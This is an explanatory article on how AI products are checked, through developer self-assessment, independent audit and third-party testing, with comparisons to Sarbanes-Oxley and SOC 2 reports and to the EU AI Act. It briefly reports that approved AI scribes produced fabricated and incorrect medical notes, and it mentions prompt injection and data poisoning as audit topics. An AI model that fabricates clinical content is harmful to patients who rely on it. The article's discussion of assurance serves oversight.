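# Developer self-assessment and independent audit of AI products

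## What self-assessment, audit and evaluation each do

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) products make claims about what a product is for, how often it errs and what safeguards surround it. In a self-assessment, people who work for the developer or under its direction judge the product or the company's own practices. In an independent audit, an outside party with access to non-public evidence checks the developer's claims and practices against a written standard. In a third-party evaluation, someone who is neither the developer nor the customer tests how the product behaves. Buyers, regulators and developers disagree about how much of this checking a developer can do for itself, both for ordinary products sold to businesses and public bodies and for the most capable general-purpose models, whose makers are called frontier developers in the policy literature.

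Suppose a hospital wants outside testers to evaluate a company's generative AI assistant for summarising patient records before doctors rely on it. The testers need to know which version they are testing, since the company may run several at once and may have rewritten the assistant's instructions since the sales demonstration. They need to know what the assistant is for, because a summary that helps a ward doctor may be useless to an anaesthetist. They also need a list of the failures the company has already seen, or they will spend time rediscovering some and miss others. Someone has to confirm all this before testing begins, and the company, which knows the answers best, also has an interest in selling the product.

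AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025) describes a test that SoftServe, a consulting firm, ran that year on an application created by Changi General Hospital in Singapore. The application summarises colonoscopy and tissue reports and recommends follow-up. The testers ran about 100 anonymised reports through it and compared the output with answers from medical specialists, first on eight key facts (such as the number of polyps) and then on the recommendation. The work took the two organisations about 30 hours. Hospital staff slightly changed the application's prompt so that a script could read the output, so the tested configuration was not quite the one clinicians would use. The application sometimes made the right recommendation despite getting an underlying fact wrong. The scores remain confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how well the application did.

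### From the claim to the test

The developer first makes a claim about the product. The product must then pass a check, called a gate, before it goes to third-party evaluation. In the hospital example, the company might state that version 3.2 summarises discharge letters for ward doctors and sometimes omits doses from scanned pages. At the gate, someone compares that statement with the company's release records, internal test results and complaint log. The third-party testers then give the assistant real records and count its mistakes. Most of the argument about self-assessment and audit is over who should do the check at the gate.

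Auditors and testers look at different things. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the two main international standards bodies' vocabulary for product checks of all kinds, describes testing as determining a characteristic of an object by a set procedure. An auditor gathers information and judges how far the object meets requirements set beforehand. Good results in one do not guarantee good results in the other. A company can keep immaculate records of an assistant that leaves out allergies. If a company has an accurate assistant but no reliable record of which version its customers are running, a good test score is weak evidence of how the assistant will perform next month.

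Sources differ on how strictly to separate technical testing from checks on process. Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot, which included the Changi test, required technical testing rather than a check on process, and the tester had to be a different organisation from the one that built or deployed the application, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*. For frontier developers, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes both kinds of work in auditing. It defines "verification" as confirming that a specific claim is true and "evaluation" as measuring the properties of a system or of the organisation behind it, and auditors would do both. The distinction still matters in a combined audit, because evidence for a claim about record-keeping does not show how a system behaves.

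Supply Ontario, the provincial procurement agency, invited vendors of AI scribes to bid and approved 20 of them. AI scribes are tools that listen to a medical consultation and draft the note. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reports that 11 of the 20 had submitted no third-party audit report, no accounting firm's report on their controls and no certificate under ISO 27001, the main information security standard. Five had left out threat and privacy assessments that the bidding rules required. Evaluators had also noticed inaccuracies in the notes that most of the approved systems produced. According to the C.D. Howe Institute (2026), clinical and technical staff from the province's health bodies found at least one problem with each of the 20 vendors. More than half included incorrect medical information, and 45 per cent showed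 fabricated content.

In Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run*, Ontario doctors who use these tools argue that the headlines about fabricated notes missed the bigger finding, which was that the agency relied on what vendors reported about themselves. That is a fair reading of the missing documents, but it does not explain why vendors were approved even after evaluators had seen bad notes themselves. Independent evidence adds little to an approval process if products that fail the check can still be approved.

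### Three jobs for a self-assessment

A developer's self-assessment can do three quite different jobs at the gate, and much of the dispute comes from mixing them up.

Self-assessment can show that a product is ready for someone else to examine. NHS England uses it this way in the notice for its *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry* (2025), which invites suppliers of AI notetaking tools to "self-declare compliance" with its standards. Each supplier submits, among other things, a completed assessment of the tool's clinical safety and data protection, proof that it has registered the tool as a medical device in the lowest risk class, evidence of benefit in the health service, short demonstration videos and a declaration signed by an authorised officer. A central team checks that the file is complete, and the supplier has to keep it current. NHS England's *NHS backs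 AI notetaking to free up more face-to-face care* (2026) announced the first list, of 19 suppliers, in January 2026. According to the web page for NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry*, "all assurance and decision-making" stays with the local hospital or practice. A place on the list therefore shows that a supplier has submitted the required documents, which the buyer still has to review.

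A self-assessment can also decide which products receive closer scrutiny. IBM proposed a version of this in a comment to the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), quoted in NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024). Every organisation deploying an AI system would first make a rough assessment of its potential for harm, based on its intended use, its users, how heavily they depend on it and how much it does automatically. For high-risk uses, the organisation would then document its assessment in detail and keep it in a form that others could audit. Mistakes in the first assessment are harder to correct than gaps in a readiness file. If the maker of the hospital assistant classifies it as office software, for example, no outsider will examine the records that would show the error.

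A self-assessment can replace outside scrutiny. The company examines its own product, states that it meets the requirements, and sells it. If the statement is wrong, users are likely to be the ones who find out.

An argument for using self-assessment for one of these jobs is often no argument for using it for another. Developers know their products and have the internal evidence, which is a good reason to let them prepare the file but a much weaker reason to treat the file as conclusive. A conflict of interest is a strong reason not to let a developer certify itself, but hardly a reason to stop it from writing down known failures for a tester. NTIA holds that self-assessments will often be the starting point for independent evaluations and also that they are unlikely to be sufficient. These statements are consistent because the first is about preparing for independent evaluation and the second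 is about replacing it. In practice, a document can end up being used for a different job without anyone deciding that it should. For example, a hospital short of staff could easily read a product's place on a self-certified list as an approval.

### The vocabulary of assurance

Most of the other terms in the debate come from accounting, where outsiders have long checked what companies say about themselves. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 governs some of these checks.

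An assertion is a statement that the developer takes responsibility for and someone else can check. "Between January and June we logged every error that a customer reported to us" qualifies, but "Our assistant is safe" hardly does. *AT Section 101*, a standard of the US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), defines an assertion as a declaration about whether something conforms to chosen criteria. It requires the company to take responsibility for its assertion and not to base it solely on the auditor's work. A developer that only repeats what an auditor found about its product has not made its own assessment.

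Criteria are the written standard against which someone judges the claim. Under the PCAOB standard, they must be free from bias, relevant to the matter, complete enough to include anything that would change the conclusion, and precise enough for competent people to get similar measurements. "Summaries should be accurate" is not precise enough. "Two physicians, working separately, find no missing allergy in 500 sampled summaries" is much better, though it covers only allergies. Different criteria can lead to different conclusions about the same thing. The accountants' example is customer satisfaction, which one company might measure by complaints resolved and another by repeat purchases within three months. AI products often lack agreed criteria, and NTIA's *AI System Evaluations* (2024) reports that commenters disagreed about whether independent audits are possible before such criteria exist.

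Attestation is a report by an independent practitioner on whether another party's assertion, or the matter it describes, meets the criteria. For example, the assistant's maker might assert that only authorised staff could open patient records last year. An accounting firm that tests the access controls and reports on that assertion has attested to it. Product standards use the word more broadly. In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, a maker's own statement of conformity is also an attestation, called a declaration. A vendor who offers a hospital an "attestation" may therefore mean either an accountant's report or a letter from its own compliance department.

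Under IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the international standard for assurance work other than audits and reviews of historical financial information, an attestation gives either reasonable assurance or a lower level, limited assurance. To give reasonable assurance on the earlier assertion about the error log, the practitioner might ask a sample of hospitals what they had reported, trace each report into the log, and then give a positive opinion that the log is complete in all material respects. For limited assurance, interviewing the support manager and comparing monthly totals might be enough, and the practitioner would conclude only that nothing had come to their attention to suggest that the log was materially incomplete. American practice similarly distinguishes an "examination" from a "review". Even reasonable assurance falls short of certainty, since practitioners work from samples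 and from evidence that is more often persuasive than conclusive. Lowering the level of assurance doesn't make vague criteria acceptable, because IAASB treats criteria that are unsuitable for reasonable assurance as unsuitable for limited assurance too.

The remaining terms describe who does the checking. In the ISO/IEC scheme, the first party is whoever provides the product, the second party is someone with a user's interest in it, such as a buyer, and a third party is independent of the provider and has no such interest. The category depends on who controls the work, so a consultant who works under the developer's direction is still first party, and testers whom the hospital controls are second party. The Changi test is hard to classify because the hospital was both developer and user and designed the test jointly with the outside firm, so how independent it was depends on how far the hospital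 steered the work. The definition does not depend on who pays. An auditor whom the developer chooses and pays can count as a third party, though whether that is good enough is disputed.

### Where generative models strain these terms

Accountants devised these ideas for subjects that are fairly stable, which generative models are not. People can use the hospital assistant for tasks its maker never listed, such as drafting a referral or answering a question about dosage, so criteria that were complete for summarising may leave out what matters for those tasks. The assistant can also summarise the same record differently on two occasions, which makes consistent measurement harder and small samples less informative. The Changi team concluded that its 100 or so documents could not capture the variety of reports the application would process.

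An AI product can change after release, whereas an accountant can attest to a past year because the year is over. The developer may replace the model, rewrite its instructions or connect new tools before the auditor finishes the report, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks. The vendor may not control some of these changes, since many products run on a model that another company trained. They argue that an audit of such a vendor would be fully credible only if someone had also audited the underlying model. *Mind the Gap*, a paper from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, accepts that some assurance methods already work for narrower kinds of AI but describes those for generative models as in their infancy.

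People hold three views on who should assess AI products. The first is that buyers and regulators can rely on developers' own assessments. The second is that an independent auditor should check a developer's claims before anyone relies on them. The third is that the developer can assess its product first, but outsiders should then verify the result.

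## How attestation works in financial reporting

Financial reporting offers a precedent for each of these views. Section 404(a) of the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the management of every public company to assess, and state in each annual report, whether the company's internal control over financial reporting was effective at the end of the year. At larger companies, Section 404(b) also requires the company's independent auditor to attest to that assessment. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, traces the rules to accounting failures at Enron, WorldCom and other companies from 2001 onwards, which led to bankruptcies and hurt thousands of shareholders and employees.

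Internal control over financial reporting is the set of procedures meant to keep errors out of a company's accounts. According to the Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2019), those errors may come from bad arithmetic, misapplied accounting rules or fraud. The controls should give reasonable assurance that the financial statements are reliable and follow US generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP).

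### One company's year

Suppose the maker of the hospital assistant is a US public company, large enough to need the auditor's attestation, with a financial year that ends on 31 December. On 1 October a hospital pays it $120,000 for a year's subscription. The company can count only $30,000 as revenue for that financial year, because it will have delivered three of the twelve months of service by 31 December. An executive who is short of a sales target might want to count the full $120,000.

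Management designs a control against this. Each month a finance manager compares every new contract with the revenue schedule, corrects any differences, and signs and dates the comparison. During the year, company staff who do not operate the control pick a few months and repeat the comparison. They test the controls over payroll, purchasing and access to the accounting software in much the same way. Management then assesses the results against a recognised framework, usually the one from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), and reports whether the controls were effective on 31 December. It cannot report that they were effective if it knows of a material weakness, the most serious grade of problem.

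The auditor does its own tests under the PCAOB's current standard, *AS 2201*, using the same framework as management. It starts with the financial statements, works out where a large error could arise, and picks the controls that should stop it. For subscription revenue, the auditor might follow one contract from the hospital's signature to the ledger, questioning staff at each step. It then tests whether the monthly comparison would catch errors if the manager did it properly, and whether the manager did it properly. *AS 2201* ranks the possible tests by the evidence they usually give, from asking people, the weakest, to watching them work, inspecting documents and repeating the control. Asking alone is never enough to conclude that a control works.

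The auditor may also use some of the company's own testing. The amount depends on how competent and objective the testers were and on how risky the control is. The auditor should not use the work of people with little objectivity, however competent they are. Under the same rule, an AI auditor could reuse results from a separate quality team at the developer, but would have to repeat tests run by engineers whose bonuses depended on the release date. A careful self-assessment can therefore make an audit cheaper without determining its outcome.

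Suppose the auditor finds that the finance manager skipped the comparison in August and September and nobody noticed. That is a deficiency, and the auditor has to rate its severity. The rating depends on whether there is a reasonable possibility that the controls will miss a misstatement and how large the misstatement could be, not on whether the accounts were actually wrong. If the controls could well miss an error big enough to matter to investors, the company has a material weakness. A less severe problem that still deserves the attention of the board's audit committee is a significant deficiency, and the auditor reports anything smaller to management. Another control, such as a detailed quarterly review that would have caught the same errors, can reduce the severity.

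Before giving an opinion, the auditor obtains a letter in which management accepts responsibility for the controls and states that it has disclosed every deficiency it found. Management must also state that it did not use the auditor's tests as a basis for its own assessment. If management refuses to provide the letter, the auditor has to withdraw from the audit or decline to give an opinion.

One material weakness is enough for an adverse opinion. If management left the weakness out of its own assessment, the auditor's report must disclose the omission and describe the weakness. Management therefore writes its assessment knowing that the auditor may contradict it in public.

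The auditor's opinion has limits that a buyer of AI products should recognise. It applies to a particular date, although the auditor gathers evidence over a longer period. If management replaces a bad control early enough for the auditor to test the new one, the company can receive a clean opinion as of 31 December even though the old control failed for months. The auditor does not have to search for problems less serious than a material weakness, and so should not report that there were none. The auditor must also warn readers in the report that controls may become inadequate when conditions change.

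The PCAOB registers the firms that audit public companies, sets their standards, inspects them and can discipline them. By law, it inspects a firm every year if the firm audits more than 100 public companies, and at least every three years otherwise. Inspectors select some of the firm's audits and check whether the evidence in the files supported the auditor's opinion. They still find audits where the evidence did not support the opinion, though significantly fewer in the 2025 inspections than in 2024, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

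### Judging the assessment or the controls

Under the PCAOB's Auditing Standard No. 2, adopted in 2004, auditors gave one opinion on whether management's assessment of internal control was fairly stated and another on whether the controls were effective. *Auditing Standard No. 5* (2007), later renumbered AS 2201, replaced it for financial years ending on or after 15 November 2007 and dropped the opinion on management's assessment. GAO explains that the new standard was meant to cut procedures that the PCAOB thought an effective audit did not need.

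Under the 2004 standard, the auditor's two opinions could differ. If management at the assistant's maker honestly reported a material weakness in its revenue controls, the auditor could give a favourable opinion on the assessment, because it was accurate, and an adverse opinion on the controls, because they were ineffective. Under the 2007 standard, the auditor gives only the adverse opinion. Management must still assess the controls, and the auditor still checks that the assessment contains what the rules require, but the auditor uses its own evidence to reach its opinion on the controls.

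The rules describe the auditor's task somewhat awkwardly. Section 404(b) still refers to attesting to management's assessment. AS 2201 opens by describing an audit of that assessment, but then defines the audit's objective as an opinion on the controls themselves.

The same choice arises for an AI product. Suppose the developer states that its assistant omits the dose from one scanned page in ten. An auditor could confirm the figure, and the hospital could still decide the product is unusable. At the gate, the accuracy of the statement matters a great deal, because the testers will measure performance later. The opinion that financial auditors gave up in 2007 is therefore closer to the gate's purpose than the one they kept.

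The separate opinion on management's assessment was easier to drop in finance because auditors had to test the controls anyway, and the assessment mainly stated whether those controls were effective. A developer's statement about a generative product contains more information, including the version, the intended users, the failures so far and the tests behind each figure. An outsider who examined only the product could not reconstruct most of this. AI auditing could reasonably adopt the 2007 rule that auditors must gather their own evidence, while keeping an explicit opinion on the developer's claims.

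### Which companies are exempt

Every public company has to make the Section 404(a) assessment. The exemptions concern the auditor's attestation. As of June 2025, GAO lists three exempt groups:

- companies with less than $75 million of shares in public hands;
- companies with at least $75 million but less than $700 million of such shares, if their annual revenue is below $100 million;
- "emerging growth companies", which have annual revenue below $1.235 billion and meet certain other tests, for at most five years.

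Congress made the exemption for the smallest companies permanent in 2010 and added the one for emerging growth companies in 2012, largely because of cost. In GAO's sample, which does not represent all public companies, the median company paid $219,000 (13 per cent) more in audit fees in the year it lost its exemption. The exemption thresholds remain a political question. *Reassessing Sarbanes-Oxley* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), the papers for a House hearing in June 2025, includes a draft bill that would require the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, to revise some of them.

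US law lets many companies report on their own internal controls without an auditor's opinion on those controls, but an independent auditor must still examine their financial statements. Researchers have used this exemption to compare companies with and without the auditor's check on controls. Someone who favours self-assessment for AI could fairly cite the exemption, but an AI developer that assesses itself and sells its product without any outside testing has no equivalent of the financial statement audit.

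### SOC 2, the report that AI vendors show customers

A hospital that asks an AI vendor for independent evidence will most often receive a SOC 2 report, an attestation report on a service company's controls over its systems and its customers' data. An independent accounting firm issues it under standards from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). The report grew out of the same tradition as the Section 404 audit, but no general law requires it, and vendors obtain one because customers ask for it.

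The vendor's management first writes a description of the system. For the hospital assistant, this would cover what the service does, the software and staff behind it, the data it handles and the controls that protect it. Management then asserts in writing that the description is fair and that the controls meet the criteria. The accounting firm tests the controls and gives its opinion, and the customer receives all of this together. The description sets the limits of the examination. A vendor may exclude its suppliers' controls as long as the description discloses this, so the examination may not cover the company that trained the underlying model.

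Reports come in two types. In a Type 1 report, the accountant gives an opinion on whether the description was fair and the controls were suitably designed as of a single date. In a Type 2 report, the opinion also covers whether the controls operated effectively over a period, often six or twelve months, and the accountant lists the tests and their results. Suppose the vendor requires two engineers to approve any change to the assistant's instructions. For a Type 1 report dated 30 June, the accountant would check that the rule existed and that the system was set up to enforce it. For a Type 2 report on January to June, the accountant would check a sample of the changes made in those months for both approvals. If three changes in a sample of 40 had only one approval, the accountant would list them in the report but might still give a favourable overall opinion, so the buyer has to read the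 results as well as the opinion.

EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its trust services criteria* lists the areas the criteria cover as security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Security is compulsory, and the vendor chooses which of the others to include. None of the current criteria is specific to AI, but they can still apply to an AI product. The rule about two approvals, for example, is an ordinary control over software changes. Processing integrity is the area closest to the quality of the summaries, since it concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately enough to meet the vendor's stated objectives. But a vendor can leave it out, so an assistant that regularly omits allergies from its summaries could still have a clean SOC 2 report on security. A vendor that includes processing integrity also writes the objectives.

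The AICPA is slowly changing this. In October 2026 it published a draft revision of the criteria (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). The draft adds "points of focus" on AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, data poisoning (the corruption of training data), disclosure of AI-generated outputs, management of training data and risks from automated decisions. Comments close on 15 January 2027. If approved, the revision will apply to examinations that start on or after 31 December 2027, though vendors may adopt it earlier. The AICPA is also consulting on the criteria for the system description (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*).

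Points of focus are weaker than criteria. They help management and the auditor judge whether controls meet a criterion, and Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* explains that, under the existing guidance, a vendor's controls need not address every one. If that remains the rule, a vendor could receive a favourable report under the new criteria without a control for every AI topic. The additions would have some value in making auditors and vendors discuss those topics, but they set no minimum accuracy for products.

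To cover more than SOC 2 does, the AICPA announced a joint certification on 19 October 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that certifies and insures AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. In *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, Bramwell (2026) reports that the partners call it the first comprehensive independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) says it combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, the start-up's own standard. AIUC-1 has more than 50 controls, and *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* notes that it covers matters that existing certifications do not, such as prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the text that an AI system reads.

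AIUC-1 also involves testing how the product behaves. The accounting firm KPMG (2026) obtained the certification for an AI platform of its own in August 2026, after more than 900 technical tests, including tests for invented facts and prompt injection. These tests are much closer to what a hospital wants to know than a check on approvals, although a buyer cannot learn from the number of tests how often the platform failed them.

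### Finance and AI compared

Financial attestation depends on several supports that grew up around it over decades. AI has some of them in part.

Agreed criteria are the most basic requirement. A financial auditor can call a control ineffective because GAAP defines what the accounts should show, and because auditors have a working idea of how large an error must be before it matters. Companies that sell ordinary AI products can choose from lists of controls, including AIUC-1 and ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, but they lack an agreed measure of a serious error. If an assistant omits one allergy in 2,000 summaries, an auditor has no accepted rule for deciding whether that is material. A hospital and a vendor can write a threshold into their contract, which gives an auditor good criteria for that product. But another hospital may choose a different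 threshold, which makes the two audits hard to compare.

Records made at the time let an auditor examine in January what a manager did in August. The manager's dated signature on the monthly comparison is useful because she could not have known in August which months the auditor would pick. In an August 2026 opinion piece in Accounting Today, *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) applies this point to the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would introduce audits and transparency reports for frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Germer calls the bill a meaningful step forward but argues that oversight begins too late without contemporaneous records and truly independent verification.

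The argument is at least as strong for generative products as for accounts. A financial auditor can repeat a calculation and expect the same answer, but the hospital assistant may not reproduce the summary that a doctor saw last March, even if the vendor still has the same version of the product. Unless the vendor or the hospital kept the original summary, along with the version and instructions that produced it, nobody can establish what happened. A developer that writes up its known failures just before an audit is working from memory and has an obvious incentive to leave some out.

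Keeping records is not enough, however, because auditors also need to check them against other sources. They can compare a company's ledger with bank statements and customers' invoices, which other people hold, but most logs of an AI product are held by its vendor or in the customer's own system. Auditors also need permission to look, and the Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier* observes that AI developers rarely let outsiders check their proprietary software. Accounting Today's *The AI Pecora moment*, named after the lawyer who led the US Senate's investigation of Wall Street in the 1930s, proposes that examiners demand the underlying records and treat a refusal as evidence in itself. A refusal is informative, but a vendor can have legitimate reasons for it, such as protecting a hospital's patient data, so an examiner would have to ask why before drawing a conclusion.

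A defined period is easier to arrange. A Type 2 report states the months it covers, and an auditor of an AI product can do the same and name the versions in use. AIUC-1 requires adversarial testing every quarter and a review of controls every year, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. The testing is more frequent than an annual financial audit, but a vendor that updates its assistant every week would still release about a dozen versions between tests.

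AI falls furthest behind financial reporting on personal liability. Under Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the chief executive and chief financial officer personally certify each quarterly and annual report, including that they have told the auditors about significant deficiencies in internal control. Under Section 906, an executive who wilfully certifies a report knowing that it does not meet the legal requirements faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $5 million. These penalties give an executive good reason to ask the finance manager whether she really did the comparison in August. The management assertion in a SOC 2 report carries no comparable penalty. NHS England asks an authorised officer to sign a supplier's declaration for its notetaking registry, which at least identifies someone responsible for the file. Fraud law may cover a deliberate lie in either document,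 but a hospital that relied on a careless error would usually have to pursue the company under its contract.

Accountants have to follow independence rules, but the rules for other auditors are patchy. The auditor of a public company may not keep its client's books or design its financial systems, and the lead partner must hand the audit to another partner after five years. For a SOC 2 report, the accounting firm follows the AICPA's independence rule. The AICPA has proposed revising that rule and took comments until 30 April 2026, according to Accounting Today's *AICPA proposes new rules for alternative practice structures*. A security company that tests an AI model for its developer may have strict policies of its own, but no professional body can expel it for breaking them. The problem is pressing for frontier developers in Illinois, where a new law requires the largest to have annual independent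 audits from 2028. The Chicago Tribune opinion column *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026) argues that the law describes a profession that does not exist.

The last support is inspection of the auditors themselves, and here even SOC 2 is weaker than the Section 404 audit. The PCAOB inspects audits of public companies and brokers, so SOC 2 work undergoes peer review instead, in which accountants from another firm examine a sample of it. The AICPA has issued guidance to help those reviewers identify risks in SOC 2 engagements, according to the Journal of Accountancy. For AI standards, the closest equivalent is accreditation, in which an outside body checks that a certifier is competent. *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports one such case from July. AIUC-1 also has accredited auditors. Sensiba,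 an accounting firm with provisional accreditation, names six firms in the scheme, including itself, BDO and Grant Thornton.

Accreditation mostly assesses whether a firm is able to do good audits, while PCAOB inspectors review finished audits to check whether the firm did them well. This difference will matter more if the FRONTIER Act passes, because the bill would create a competitive market of independent verifiers for frontier models, according to Fathom, an organisation that supports it. Developers may prefer a lenient verifier, which would be hard to tell from a good one unless someone reviewed its finished work.

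## The case for relying on developers' own assessments

Technology trade associations argue that AI, unlike financial reporting, has no agreed audit criteria and no inspected profession of auditors, so nobody can yet supply the audits that a law might require. Until that changes, they say, buyers and regulators should rely on developers, who know the product.

Many companies and associations took this position in 2023, when NTIA asked for comments on AI accountability. NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024) quotes the Developers Alliance, which wrote that "AI accountability measures should be voluntary, and risk should be self-assessed". The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, which represents US health insurers, described third-party audits as "immature as a mechanism to detect or mitigate adverse bias". OpenAI thought voluntary commitments were enough on some matters, including testing before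 release. TechNet (2023), a network of technology executives, said mandating independent audits would be premature.

Some of these groups accept more regulation than the Developers Alliance's wording suggests. The fullest statement of the position is BSA's *Comments on the National Information and Telecommunications Administration AI Accountability Policy*, also from 2023, written for business software companies such as Microsoft and Salesforce. BSA asked Congress to require impact assessments for high-risk uses of AI. In these assessments, a company's own staff review a system's purpose, data, design and test results. BSA objected only to compulsory checks by outsiders.

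The associations have made the same argument against newer bills, most of them aimed at frontier developers. In *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, Bos (2026) testified for the trade association NetChoice against the bill that became Illinois's audit law. Two other associations, CCIA and SIIA (2026), opposed a similar audit requirement in Massachusetts in July. They prefer Virginia's approach of having a state department study whether objective measures of AI risk exist and whether the state could license independent verifiers. TechNet has shifted its position further than the others. TechNet (2025) still held that existing law could manage most AI risks, but it called for a federal framework for evaluating national security risks in its statement on the FRONTIER Act.

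### Knowledge and speed

The maker of the hospital assistant has the complaint log, records of failed experiments and the engineers who know why scanned pages cause trouble. An outside auditor would have to get all of this from the company. NTIA accepted in 2024 that internal evaluations were more mature and robust than independent ones. TechNet had made a stronger claim in 2023, writing that some sophisticated developers' internal audit programmes "far surpass third-party options". It offered no evidence for the comparison, and the claim covers only developers that already have strong programmes.

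The developer's knowledge also has a limit, as BSA itself points out. The developer understands the system's data and known weaknesses, but what people do with the system is known to the company that uses it. The assistant's maker may not know that night staff are using it to draft referrals.

Large developers can make self-assessment more credible by separating the people who judge a product from those who build it. BSA suggests several layers of review within a company. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) considers whether internal auditors should examine the model, the system around it or the company's governance, how often they should do so, and whether they should be employees, outsiders or both. Such a team could see trade secrets that a company would hesitate to show an independent auditor. Its work would still be self-assessment, because the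 company directs it, but would deserve more weight than a review by the product team.

Self-assessment is also faster. An outside audit can be out of date before it is finished, but a developer can repeat its own tests on every release before any hospital receives it. The App Association argues in *ACT Comments re NTIA AI Accountability RFI* (2023) that developers must examine their work continuously. This is a convincing reason to make developers test each release, though an outsider could still check a sample of those tests afterwards.

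### Criteria, confidentiality and cost

Bos objects that auditors would lack clear criteria. The Illinois bill forbade companies to release a model that posed "unreasonable" catastrophic risk, and she asks whether a 0.1 per cent or 0.01 per cent chance would count as reasonable. The bill also referred to "meaningful" human oversight without specifying whether a person must review every decision or every tenth. She argues that an audit against such terms would be "theater". BSA adds that without common standards, auditors will measure against different benchmarks and companies will choose the auditor whose methods suit them.

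These objections also count against self-assessment. If nobody can tell whether a 0.1 per cent risk is unreasonable, the developer cannot honestly declare that it has met the requirement either. A company that chooses its own criteria and assessors has even more freedom than one that shops for an auditor. A narrower and stronger argument is that a premature audit could leave a buyer worse informed, because readers know to discount what a company writes about itself but may trust an auditor's report far more than its vague criteria justify. That danger has shrunk for ordinary business products since 2023, because auditors can now check them against definite criteria in standards such as AIUC-1, but it remains serious for audits of catastrophic risk from frontier models.

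Outside audits also create a confidentiality problem. An auditor may need trade secrets, customers' personal data or access to the system itself, and BSA warns that each creates a new risk of leaks. BSA also wants companies to keep their assessments private, because staff who expect publication will write down fewer problems. Companies would instead certify that they had done the assessment, and regulators could ask for the document during an investigation. Candour inside the company is worth protecting, but a hospital deciding whether to use a product would learn only that an assessment existed, which would be of little help.

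The usual cost figure comes from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *NTIA AI Accountability 6 12 23* (2023), which said that "audits and assessments" could cost "hundreds of thousands of dollars" and warned that start-ups might merge or stay out of the market. The Chamber gave no source. Because the figure covers both audits and assessments, it cannot be used to work out how much more an audit costs than a careful self-assessment. Other commenters told NTIA that the cost is small compared with the cost of developing a system, or that it varies widely with a company's size and the complexity of its data. NTIA concluded that the costs were manageable, for example by building on the company's internal work.

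Even a modest audit fee could still ruin a small vendor with one product and five hospital customers. This argument is much weaker against the recent bills. CCIA and SIIA warn about small businesses and start-ups, but the Massachusetts requirement they opposed applied to large frontier developers.

### What EU law leaves to the provider

The EU AI Act allows developers to assess many of the products it classes as high-risk themselves. Before sale, a high-risk system must go through conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that it meets the Act's requirements. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including biometrics, education, hiring and credit scoring, and for most of them the provider (usually the developer) carries out this procedure without an outside assessor. AI can also be high-risk when it forms part of a product covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical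 devices and toys. The European Commission's *Article 43* sets out the assessment routes for Annex III, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, contains the current rule for Annex I products and the new dates.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it before sale | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
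| Annex III biometric systems | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards; otherwise an outside body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under Annex I | Whoever the product's own law requires | 2 August 2028 |

A company that sells software for ranking job applicants follows a procedure called internal control, which Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces. The company first verifies that its quality management system, which includes written procedures for design, testing and data, meets the Act's rules. Next it uses its technical documentation to judge whether the software meets the requirements for high-risk systems, which cover risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. It then verifies that its design process and its plan for monitoring the software after sale match that documentation.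 Finally it signs a declaration of conformity, applies the CE mark and registers the software in an EU database. It has to keep the file for ten years in case an authority asks for it, but no outsider has to read it before the first employer uses the software.

An earlier self-assessment can exempt a product from this procedure. A provider may conclude that its system is not high-risk because it poses no significant risk, even though it falls under a listed use. The provider must write down its reasons and register the system, and authorities can ask to see the assessment. The Omnibus has reduced the information that the provider must register.

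Outside assessments of biometric systems are carried out by a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to assess products. The provider has to use one if harmonised standards (the official European technical standards) do not exist or it has applied them only in part, unless it can rely on official common specifications instead. The American trade associations treat missing standards as a reason to do without outside assessors, whereas EU law treats them as a reason to bring one in for biometrics, on the view that a company with no standard to follow needs more checking.

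How the hospital assistant is assessed depends on medical device law. If that law requires an outside body to assess the assistant, the same assessment covers the AI requirements. Some other product laws let a manufacturer avoid outside assessment by applying harmonised standards. The Omnibus confirms that manufacturers keep this option when such a product contains high-risk AI, provided the standards or specifications they apply also cover the AI requirements.

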